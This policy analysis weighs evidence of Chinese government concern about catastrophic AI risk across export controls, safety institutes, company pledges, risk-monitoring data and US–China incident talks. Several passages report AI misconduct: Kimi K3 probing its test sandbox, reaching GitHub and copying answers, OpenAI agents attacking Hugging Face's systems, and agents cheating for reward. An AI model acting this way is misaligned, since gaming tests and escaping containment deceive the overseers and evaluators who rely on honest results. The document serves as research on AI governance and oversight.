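The ministry emphasised **preventing misuse**. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes its spokesperson in English as warning that if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained the attack tools, they could threaten "the shared security of humanity". Xinhua printed the argument in Chinese the same day, so it was not only for foreigners. Preventing misuse accounts for the ban on attack tools and the draft's licence requirement for AI that finds software vulnerabilities. It also fits the exemption for online access, since a company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse harmful requests and block users.

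However, concern about misuse does not explain why a company should need a licence to export a model because it ranks among the ten safest in the world, or why licences are easy to get for new open models, whose safeguards users can remove. The biomedical section bans the export of techniques that make pathogens more dangerous, but Akin's list of the AI clauses includes none on models that help people design pathogens. The controls also do little about loss of control, because a model could escape from a data centre in Hangzhou without anyone exporting it.

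**Protecting know-how** explains more of the draft than any other motive, including the clauses on chips and computing clusters, the ranking for training efficiency and the inclusion of solar power. The Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) spoke of preventing an outflow of core technologies. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, a commentary from the Hong Kong outlet HK01, says that China is at or near the front in most of the listed technologies. Companies that publish weights give some know-how away, but they usually still keep their training data and training code secret.

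**Bargaining with Washington** is a possible motive that fits China's earlier additions to the catalogue. In 2020 China added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business. More recent additions covered rare earths and battery materials, on which other countries depend. HK01 expects the new items to serve as a counterweight to American chip controls. The ministry published them five weeks before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen.

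The timing is weaker evidence of bargaining than it seems, because the ministry had been discussing such limits with companies since about June. The exemptions are a bigger problem for the bargaining explanation. American businesses use Chinese AI mainly through downloads and online services, so a government that wanted leverage over them would have kept the power to cut off both. Bargaining explains the solar clauses better than the AI clauses.

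**Keeping firms under Chinese jurisdiction** became a priority after the case of Manus, an AI-agent start-up. Manus moved its headquarters and key staff from China to Singapore in 2025, and that December the American company Meta agreed to buy it. China's economic planners ordered the deal undone in April 2026, and in August Manus said it would stay independent. ChinaTalk argues that the registration of foreign takeovers effectively turns this case into a rule, so a company can no longer escape Chinese control by moving abroad. The desire to keep firms under Chinese jurisdiction also helps explain why the draft covers agents in such detail. According to South Reviews, one of the draft's thresholds is the ability to run at least 60 agents at once. But this motive doesn't explain the ban on attack tools or the clauses on chips.

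A few items fit none of these motives well, such as licences for software that translates China's minority languages. ChinaTalk groups them with state security, which here probably means surveillance and intelligence.

### Estimating the ratio clause by clause

The table gives rough estimates of how likely a government would be to include each clause in such a draft if it were concerned about catastrophic AI risk, and if it had only the other three motives.

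| Clause | If concerned | If unconcerned | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on exporting AI attack tools | 65% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Licences for the core technology of top models | 55% | 50% | 1.1 |
| Licences for chip, memory and cluster technology | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Registration of foreign takeovers | 60% | 60% | 1.0 |
| Near-automatic licences for new open models | 60% | 75% | 0.8 |

Together these give a ratio of about 1.1, which would raise an estimate of 30% to about 33%. The ministry's talk of human control adds almost no evidence, because it repeats a phrase the leadership had already approved.

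The figure for the ban on attack tools is the least certain, because the ban's scope is unclear. If it covers only products made for attacking computer systems, China gives up very little, since few companies sell such products openly and any government would rather keep them from its enemies. If it also covers general models that can write advanced malicious code, it could stop Alibaba or DeepSeek from publishing the weights of their best models. They could not rely on the automatic licences, which cover technologies on the restricted list but not banned ones.

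A wide ban would be much better evidence. If 40% of concerned governments and 15% of unconcerned ones would adopt it, the ratio would be 2.7, and an estimate of 30% would rise to about 53%. The ban would then be moderate evidence of concern about misuse, though still not about loss of control. The ratio of 1.3 in the table allows for a small chance that the ministry intends a wide ban. The final catalogue may make its intention clear, particularly if it explains how the ban applies to open-weight models.

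### Why Chinese companies weakened their models' cyber abilities

Some companies have already acted as if the ban might be broad. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg reported that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, so users cannot download the full version.

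Bloomberg links these changes to the October proposal, and fear of the proposal would explain why companies reduced their models' cyber abilities in particular. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, expects models to become dangerous in biology soon as well. But Bloomberg reports no similar reductions in biology abilities, and the proposal's AI clauses don't require any.

The dates complicate this explanation. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft. It had taken part in the ministry's earlier meetings, so it may have expected a rule. Tencent released Hy4 within weeks of the announcement. If it did so by removing material on cyber attacks from the training data, it probably made that decision before October.

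Companies also had reasons to worry about the harm itself. The security firm CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, although it did not try to enter other companies' websites. Yao, who once worked at OpenAI, said publicly that models would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm", and he may well have meant it.

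Caution was also starting to cost companies less commercially. Anthropic had already kept Mythos out of general release, and a foreign company choosing a model has little use for one that is good at breaking into networks. Commercial motives seem the most likely explanation for Alibaba's decision to hold back Qwen's weights, since it can charge for access to a model that nobody else can host. Bloomberg gives no reason for the decision. The draft encourages companies to publish their weights, by offering easy licences to those that do and imposing more controls on those that install unpublished models abroad. Officials may have privately asked Alibaba to hold the weights back, but there is no public evidence that they did.

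Companies' actions are evidence about the state only to the extent that officials caused them. If Tencent and Moonshot weakened their models because they feared the ban, they presumably think it covers general models, and they know more than outsiders about what the ministry told them. That could justify raising the ratio for the ban from 1.3 to about 1.5. The ratio for the whole draft would then be about 1.3, and an estimate of 30% would rise to about 36%.

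An outside tester could learn more by comparing the versions that companies sell in China with those they offer abroad. If companies weakened the offensive abilities of only the foreign versions, they are probably trying to avoid an export ban rather than prevent misuse, since criminals in China could misuse the models too. Weakening both versions would fit concern about misuse better, although a single version for every market is also cheaper to maintain.

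## Safety institutes, research and company pledges

Tencent and Moonshot bore the cost of weakening their models' cyber abilities. A government can also pay for safety work directly, by hiring researchers or founding an institute, and that money is a sunk cost. To judge this spending as a signal, the official needs to know how much China has spent and who paid.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

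Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. The fullest account of it is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews.

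The association is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry, one of which is CAICT, a think tank that tests AI models. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, speaks for the association in public.

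In mid-2025 the association appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by contrast, started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

The association's authority is unclear. Fu wrote that it had government support, and AI Frontiers reports that an official of the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, confirmed this. Neither said which ministry, if any, supervises it. Some of its members test models, but the association itself does not, and it has no known power to make companies submit models for testing.

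It does better on relevance. Its founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and for ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. When France and India announced their own institutes a month earlier, neither country mentioned AI that people might struggle to control.

### How experts created it

Singer and colleagues write that a small group of well-connected experts brought about the association and the government then backed it. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risk since the late 2010s. In May 2023, several signed an international statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After the Bletchley summit, they wanted a safety institute like the British and American ones, which would give them official counterparts abroad.

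At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. That July, the Party called for a system to oversee AI *anquan* (safety or security), which made the idea somewhat safer to support politically. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up competing institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute before the government had announced one. The government settled on a coalition, which let it avoid choosing among the groups.

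This history weakens the association as a signal. The leadership accepted a proposal from people it trusted, so the official can infer less about what the leadership wanted than if it had designed and funded an institute on its own initiative. The proposal cost the state almost nothing and gave China a voice among the world's safety institutes, so an unconcerned government would probably have accepted it too.

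A larger budget would be weaker evidence of concern than one might expect. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) mentions an $8.2 billion AI investment fund that the Chinese government had just announced. The British institute's £50 million, about $68 million, is less than 1% of that. A government unconcerned about catastrophic risk might well pay that much for technical knowledge and international standing.

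Access to models and the power to act on the results would matter more than money and staff. If the association could examine a company's best model before release, it would learn about dangers that an assessment of public chatbots misses. Companies would object, because the association's members include laboratories that might benefit from seeing their work. If the association could also hold back models that failed, the state would risk losing ground to American competitors each time. Money and staff alone might warrant a likelihood ratio of 1.3, but the ratio could be above 5 if the association had delayed a leading Chinese model because of a loss-of-control test.

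### Research that the state helps to fund

Some of the association's members do receive public money. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* notes that Shanghai's city government supports the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks and tests of Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered cyber attacks, biological and chemical dangers, manipulation, deception, self-replication, unsupervised AI research and collusion between AI systems. "Yellow lines" gave early warning of each danger, and "red lines" marked what a model must not do.

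AI Frontiers calls this a significant step, because Chinese laboratories had previously done little on risks such as deception. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, followed in February 2026 and proposed ways to reduce the dangers. It follows the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety should keep pace with capability, as shown by a 45-degree line on a graph of the two.

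Part of the Chinese state has helped pay for research on loss of control, which is better evidence of concern than founding an association with no budget. But the money came from the city of Shanghai, which has its own reasons to want a famous laboratory. The strength of the evidence also depends on how much of the laboratory's budget goes to frontier risks, since a few papers cost little.

Foreign readers can easily overestimate how typical this research is. The laboratory published its 2025 tests in English and did not count politically sensitive answers as a hazard. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, concluded that China cared about the same safety risks as Americans. Lingua Sinica objects that the internet regulator's own tests rely heavily on the Party's definition of safety. According to Concordia AI, CAICT similarly found that Chinese evaluations focused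 more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones tended to emphasise frontier risks. CAICT has since added frontier risks to its own benchmark.

### What 17 companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed AI safety commitments. They promised to attack their own models in search of severe threats, a practice called red-teaming, and to be open about what their models can and cannot do. They also pledged to make someone responsible for safety, protect their data and infrastructure, take suitable precautions with open-source projects and support research on the risks of large models.

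Much of the text resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies from around the world had made at the Seoul summit that May. Only one of them, Zhipu (now Z.ai), was a Chinese developer of frontier models. The main difference, Singer points out, is that the Seoul signatories promised to define levels of risk that their models should not cross and to plan what they would do if one did, while the Chinese commitments have no such red lines. If a company found in testing that its model gives useful help to a terrorist, the text would not oblige it to stop the release. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive at a time when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

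The state was involved in the commitments. CAICT announced them, and an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry led the effort. The same alliance helped produce a voluntary pledge in 2019 and 2020 that later became a basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The ministry may therefore have seen the new commitments as a first draft of regulation, although no binding rule on severe threats has followed.

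Companies renewed the commitments in July 2025, this time under the association's name and with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek did not renew its commitments. Its founder had met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang that year, so the authorities could probably have got him to sign if it had mattered much to them.

### Whether the companies complied

Zhipu was the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed later. In 2025 AI Frontiers found that none of the three had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too. The central promise was to publish a framework that sets out dangerous capabilities and explains how the company will test for them and respond to them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide with such frameworks by November 2025.

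The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stronger limits on AI, asks outside experts to grade nine leading developers. The experts rely mostly on public documents, supplemented by a questionnaire. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and France's Mistral did not answer the questionnaire in 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Not answering is a poor sign in companies that promised transparency, but it does not distinguish the Chinese companies from their Western competitors.

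The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company more than a C- for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached red lines. Competition seems to discourage costly precautions in both China and the United States, so Beijing's attitude alone probably doesn't explain poor Chinese compliance.

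Chinese companies show a few signs of investing in safety. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance had created a safety department and that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages.

### Concordia AI's measurements

Concordia AI also tests models directly. The first report from its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers and assessed four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each danger, the platform scores what a model can do and how safely it behaves, then combines the two scores into a risk index that is worst for highly capable models with poor safeguards.

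In *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, Concordia AI reported that the highest risk index reached by any model had risen by 31% for cyber attacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures describe the riskiest model at each date, so they do not show that the typical model had become more dangerous.

The Chinese models followed different patterns. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen became riskier at first and then improved on cyber, biological and chemical misuse. Biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan. Risk stayed low on all four dangers for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, but loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, from the American company xAI.

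In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a second version of the platform, it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. If the new version uses different tests, they may account for part of the rise.

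The platform also covers companies that do not follow Chinese rules, so the improvement on misuse is weak evidence of Beijing's influence. The lack of progress on loss of control is more informative. By the Shanghai laboratory's 45-degree standard, developers are falling behind on this risk, which Xi has begun to mention. The figures are as accessible to Chinese regulators as they are to foreigners.

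### The Kimi K3 test

On 7 August 2026 news spread that Moonshot's model Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment. An American company, Frontier Security, ran the test with free software written by Britain's AI Security Institute. The initial reports said the environment belonged to the institute, and Ding and Anderson still described it that way in November.

According to *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, Frontier Security gave Kimi K3 hacking problems in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. The model explored the network and found most websites blocked, but it could still reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code, because the sandbox allowed a few sites for software maintenance. It downloaded the test's public files from there and copied the answers.

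Frontier Security's chief executive told Bloomberg News that the model lacked guardrails, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. The British institute called the company's account "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said the company had set up the software wrongly. Frontier Security replied that it had used the default settings. Whoever was right, the model cheated in a test by using a gap that someone had left in the setup. It did not attack anyone else's systems, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's in July.

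An earlier test by the British institute and its American counterpart raised a more serious concern. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, found that the model was well behind the best American ones, but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The Chinese authorities let Moonshot publish the model's weights on schedule, four days after the assessment came out.

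Moonshot declined to comment to 每日经济新闻 on Frontier Security's test. Moonshot had already warned in its technical report of 27 July that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may cheat to get a reward. The company had moved its agents into more isolated virtual machines after some of them repeatedly crashed its systems. In October it removed cyber material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, against 90.5% for an unfiltered version. Nobody has independently verified these figures.

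The newspaper mentions no response from Chinese regulators, though it reports that 29 members of the US House of Representatives demanded explanations from OpenAI, and 22 from Anthropic, after those companies' more serious incidents. Chinese agencies had publicly warned about the agent program OpenClaw earlier in the year, so they were able to react quickly when they wanted to. But they may have questioned Moonshot in private, or decided that a model caught copying answers did not require a public warning, so their silence is hardly evidence either way about their level of concern.

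### From scientists and companies to the state

Chinese scientists have issued much starker warnings than their government. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," Yao told a conference in Shanghai in July 2024. His statement is good evidence of what he believes, and it shows that the authorities tolerate such warnings from a man whose scientific work Xi had praised in a public letter. But even an unconcerned government has little reason to silence him, because his speeches do it no harm and make China look responsible. If 95% of concerned governments and 85% of unconcerned ones would let him speak, then letting him speak is only weak evidence of concern, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

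| Act | Cost, and who pays | Side benefit | Visibility | Reversibility | Relevance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The association | Almost nothing: members lend their people | A voice among safety institutes | Members known, official ties unclear | Easy | High | 1.1 |
| The Shanghai laboratory's risk research | Modest: partly the city government | Technical knowledge, prestige | Published results, spending unclear | Past spending is gone, but funding can stop | High | 1.2 |
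| The 17 companies' commitments | Little: the companies, if they comply | Goodwill of regulators and customers | Text public, compliance mostly hidden | Easy: no known penalty | Partial: no red lines | 1.1 |

These acts overlap because CAICT, which announced the commitments, and the Shanghai laboratory both belong to the association. Together with the scientists' warnings, they justify a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which would raise an estimate of 30% to about 36%.

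The experts may matter more for their influence on the leadership than as evidence of its current views. Xue chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 ethical norms on human control, and he co-wrote an article in the journal *Science* that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control". Singer and colleagues think the group behind the association may have influenced the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI, which came two months after the association's launch in Paris. The timing is consistent with this, but the government had already listed AI in its national emergency plan about two weeks after the launch. Officials must have started work on that plan before the launch, so some were probably already worried by then.

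## US–China talks and the AI incident channel

Chinese diplomats met American officials in Geneva for the two governments' first official talks on AI nine months before China added AI to its national emergency plan. Attending such a meeting takes little money or effort and makes a government look responsible. Making the talks useful takes more, because a government has to send people who understand the models, tell a rival about accidents at its own companies, and keep answering when the two countries quarrel over something else. These are installment costs, meaning that they continue after the initial commitment, so years of follow-through are better evidence of concern than the promise to start.

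### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The Geneva meeting took place on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society, the American delegation's leaders were the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

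No second round followed. Asia Society mainly blames the choice of participants. The channel relied on diplomats and generalists rather than on institutions with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. It also did not survive the change of American president. Its end is therefore poor evidence of what China wanted.

Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to restart the AI dialogue, and China was more eager to announce it. China listed the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while the United States issued no comparable statement.

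On September 20, Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI with Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, during trade talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent then told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent hoped for a common view of the main risks, including agents that run out of control and misuse by non-state actors.

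After the Washington summit, both governments announced the channel for AI incidents on 26 September (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Two days later, China described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). The phrase suggests that Beijing wants the talks to help AI development as well as safety.

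In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest account of what the Americans expected. He said the two sides would exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and set up a direct line for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later Xi asked Trump for more communication on AI risks, but the official summary mentions neither the channel nor the dialogue (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

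It is unclear whether the round due by November took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that both governments had confirmed it for the 27th, but did not name a source. The newspaper says He and Bessent chaired the September talks, which it counts as the first round. Three days before the 27th, a commentary in the Chinese financial outlet Caixin still described the next round as due in November. No account of a meeting on the 27th seems to have appeared, so there is no delegation list or result to assess. If the round was delayed, either government could have been responsible, and a delay of a few weeks would be very weak evidence about Chinese concern.

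### Trade negotiators in charge

Asia Society predicted that each government's choice of where to house the dialogue would show how it thought of the problem. Both have put it under their tariff negotiators, He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, who have plenty of authority, but neither runs an institution that tests models. Asia Society also judges that China has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks to send.

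Trade negotiators can exchange concessions on one subject for concessions on another. On 12 November a China Daily editorial supported the AI dialogue but accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China. If Chinese officials hope their behaviour in the AI talks will affect US chip export rules, they have a reason to attend whether or not they worry about catastrophic risk.

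The arrangement may still help the talks last, because both presidents want to protect the trade truce. But AI could remain a minor part of the arrangement. He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer spoke again by video on 6 November, and Xinhua's report of the call covers trade restrictions but does not mention AI.

### What a working channel would need

Before the US and China could set up an AI incident channel, each government would need a domestic system that makes its major AI companies report serious incidents, according to Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff to the job, he told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

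Agreeing on the threshold will be difficult, because experts disagree about what should count. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, an American platform, would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health data portal would meet neither test, since Australia is not a party.

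Both tests would also exclude a model's failed attempt to escape from a laboratory in Hangzhou. That near miss might be the most important report for an official interested in loss of control. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks, and a near miss would fit her first category. China is more likely to report accidents than deliberate attacks, because no government will use a hotline to admit to its own hacking.

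The two governments also need to agree on terms. The White House says the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while Chinese accounts still use "artificial intelligence". This difference matters little, but a threshold for "loss of control" would fail if the Americans meant a model that resists shutdown and the Chinese meant any faulty machine. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic first goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

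The table shows which steps would be visible in China.

| Step | What outsiders could see | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report AI incidents | A binding rule with deadlines, penalties and a named recipient | The economic planners have proposed disclosure, with no rule yet |
| Someone receives the reports | A named office with technical staff | No office named |
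| The two sides agree on a threshold | A joint text, or matching accounts | None |
| They test the line | An announced drill or routine test message | None |
| China sends a warning | Perhaps nothing, unless Washington confirms it | None |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) similarly noted on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

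The first step, a reporting rule, would be the most informative for outsiders, because it would require companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot to admit failures and Beijing to enforce it. But any government wants to know about accidents in an important industry, so the rule would be evidence of concern about catastrophic risk only if it covered incidents such as AI models escaping their test environments.

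The official should not blame China alone if these steps never happen. American developers give their government access to models voluntarily, and Triolo's first requirement applies to Washington too.

### What each warning would cost

Suppose a Chinese company discovers that one of its AI agents has broken into an American bank. A warning would help the bank contain the damage, but it would also hurt the company's business abroad and invite tighter chip controls. Beijing would have to decide whether to give such a warning after every serious incident.

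If a concerned government would send such a warning 60% of the time and an unconcerned one 30% of the time, one warning has a likelihood ratio of 2 and would raise a 30% estimate that the government is concerned to about 46%. Three independent warnings would raise it to about 77%. But the warnings would not be fully independent, because an unconcerned government might have the same reason to send all three, such as getting American warnings in return. If the three had a combined likelihood ratio of 4, the estimate would rise to about 63%, still a far larger increase than the announcement of a channel could justify.

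China would learn from American warnings how the most advanced models fail, which is a considerable side benefit of the channel. The official should therefore look for warnings that China sends when it is unlikely to get anything in return.

Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well the two governments protect sensitive information. But if they protect it well, outsiders will not be able to tell a year without incidents from a year in which nobody reported any. American officials could learn more, because when an American company traced an attack to a Chinese model, they could check whether Beijing had already told them about it.

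Exchanging methods for testing models would be a smaller concession. American agencies are setting up classified evaluations, mainly of cyber abilities, and developers may submit their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. The two governments could exchange published methods without revealing anything secret. Detailed tests are more sensitive because a developer could train a model to pass them. China would also probably gain more know-how than it shared, since its models are behind.

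In the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes a more demanding topic for the next talks, which is what developers must do before they release a system. If China accepted such a duty, it would have to impose it on its own companies, and the official could check whether it had.

### Whether quarrels interrupt the talks

China has often suspended talks to punish the United States over other disputes. In July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan, after only one round the previous November. In August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended climate talks and cooperation on drugs and the return of illegal migrants. In Shenzhen, Xi praised the results of cooperation on drugs and migrants, so China does resume cooperation it has suspended. But an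 incident channel has to work during a dispute. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

The American chip rule of 16 November 2026, which restricts China's access to rented overseas data centres, was a serious provocation. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's own department directed and wrote the rule with the National Security Council. China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated the two presidents' understandings and warned of countermeasures.

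Yet Xi met Trump as planned three days later. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader. On 24 November China extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that American manufacturers need, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

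The cases differ too much to show that China protects AI talks better than it protected nuclear ones. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, and weapons for the island anger it more than limits on chips. It was also never keen on the nuclear talks, whereas it values a trade truce that lasts until 10 January 2027. According to the Straits Times, Xi also wants stable relations before a Party congress in 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, spoke of "having some patience" but said that China still had "many options".

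More importantly, China also kept its other talks going. Officials from both countries met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November to discuss farm trade (Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*). If Beijing treats AI safety and farm trade alike, its patience shows that it wants good relations, and the official cannot infer any special concern about AI. The evidence is even weaker because China may not have held an AI meeting after the chip rule.

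A better test of China's concern would be a dispute in which it cancelled trade meetings but kept sending technical staff to the AI talks. If 30% of concerned governments and 10% of unconcerned ones would do that, the likelihood ratio would be 3, and a 30% estimate that China is concerned would rise to about 56%. If China suspended the AI talks too, it would be harder to conclude that it is unconcerned, because a government can interrupt talks about a danger it takes seriously. China suspended climate talks in 2022 although it was investing heavily in clean energy.

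| Act | Cost to the state | Side benefit | Visibility | Reversibility | Relevance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attending in Geneva, 2024 | Almost none | A chance to protest at chip controls | Meeting public, content mostly private | Easy: no second round | Partial: AI risks in general | 1.1 |
| Agreeing to the dialogue and channel, 2026 | Small until China has to report something | Calmer relations, American know-how | Both governments announced it, details missing | Easy | High if it covers loss of control | 1.2 |
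| Keeping relations open after the chip rule, November 2026 | Some: China held back retaliation | The trade truce | Leaders' meeting and trade steps public | Easy: countermeasures remain possible | Low: nothing specific to AI | 1.0 |

The first two acts overlap as evidence, since a government that found one meeting worthwhile would probably agree to another. A combined likelihood ratio of about 1.2 would raise a 30% estimate to about 34%.

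## Actions that would be costly enough to show concern

If China warned Washington about an accident at a Chinese company, it would give up more than it did by agreeing to an incident channel. Other acts would cost it even more. The seven discussed here are listed roughly in order of increasing cost. Under the separating condition, each is informative only if its cost is greater than b + p, the reward for being believed plus the side benefit. If the cost is greater than b + p + v, even a concerned government will refuse.

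### Publishing dangerous-capability tests

China could require its leading developers to publish the results of tests that measure how much their models help with biological weapons or cyber attacks, and whether the models evade human control. Testing costs little compared with training, so the main harm to the companies would be to their reputations. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) cites a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published such results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without disclosing the results.

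Even an unconcerned government would let companies publish good test scores, because companies can choose tests that their models will pass and good scores help promote the models. It would have less reason to publish a failing score for a company as prominent as Alibaba, so doing that would be stronger evidence of concern. Outsiders can check scores especially well when a model is open-weight, because anyone can download it and repeat the tests.

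### A law as strict as California's

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, is a useful yardstick because it directly addresses catastrophic risk. According to Zhang and colleagues, every large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks. The framework must explain how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and what precautions it will take if a model has them. These capabilities include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and evasion of the developer's control. Developers must report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million.

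SB 53 sets a fairly low standard. Each developer writes its own framework, so a Chinese copy of the law would not by itself show that Beijing was willing to slow developers down. New York's similar law, which takes effect in January 2027, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations.

Zhang and colleagues want China to require tests for catastrophic risk and "frontier safety policies", which commit a developer to particular safeguards if its model crosses particular thresholds. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and they would put these duties in the first two. They compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Chinese regulators could build on the detailed standard they already apply to chatbots.

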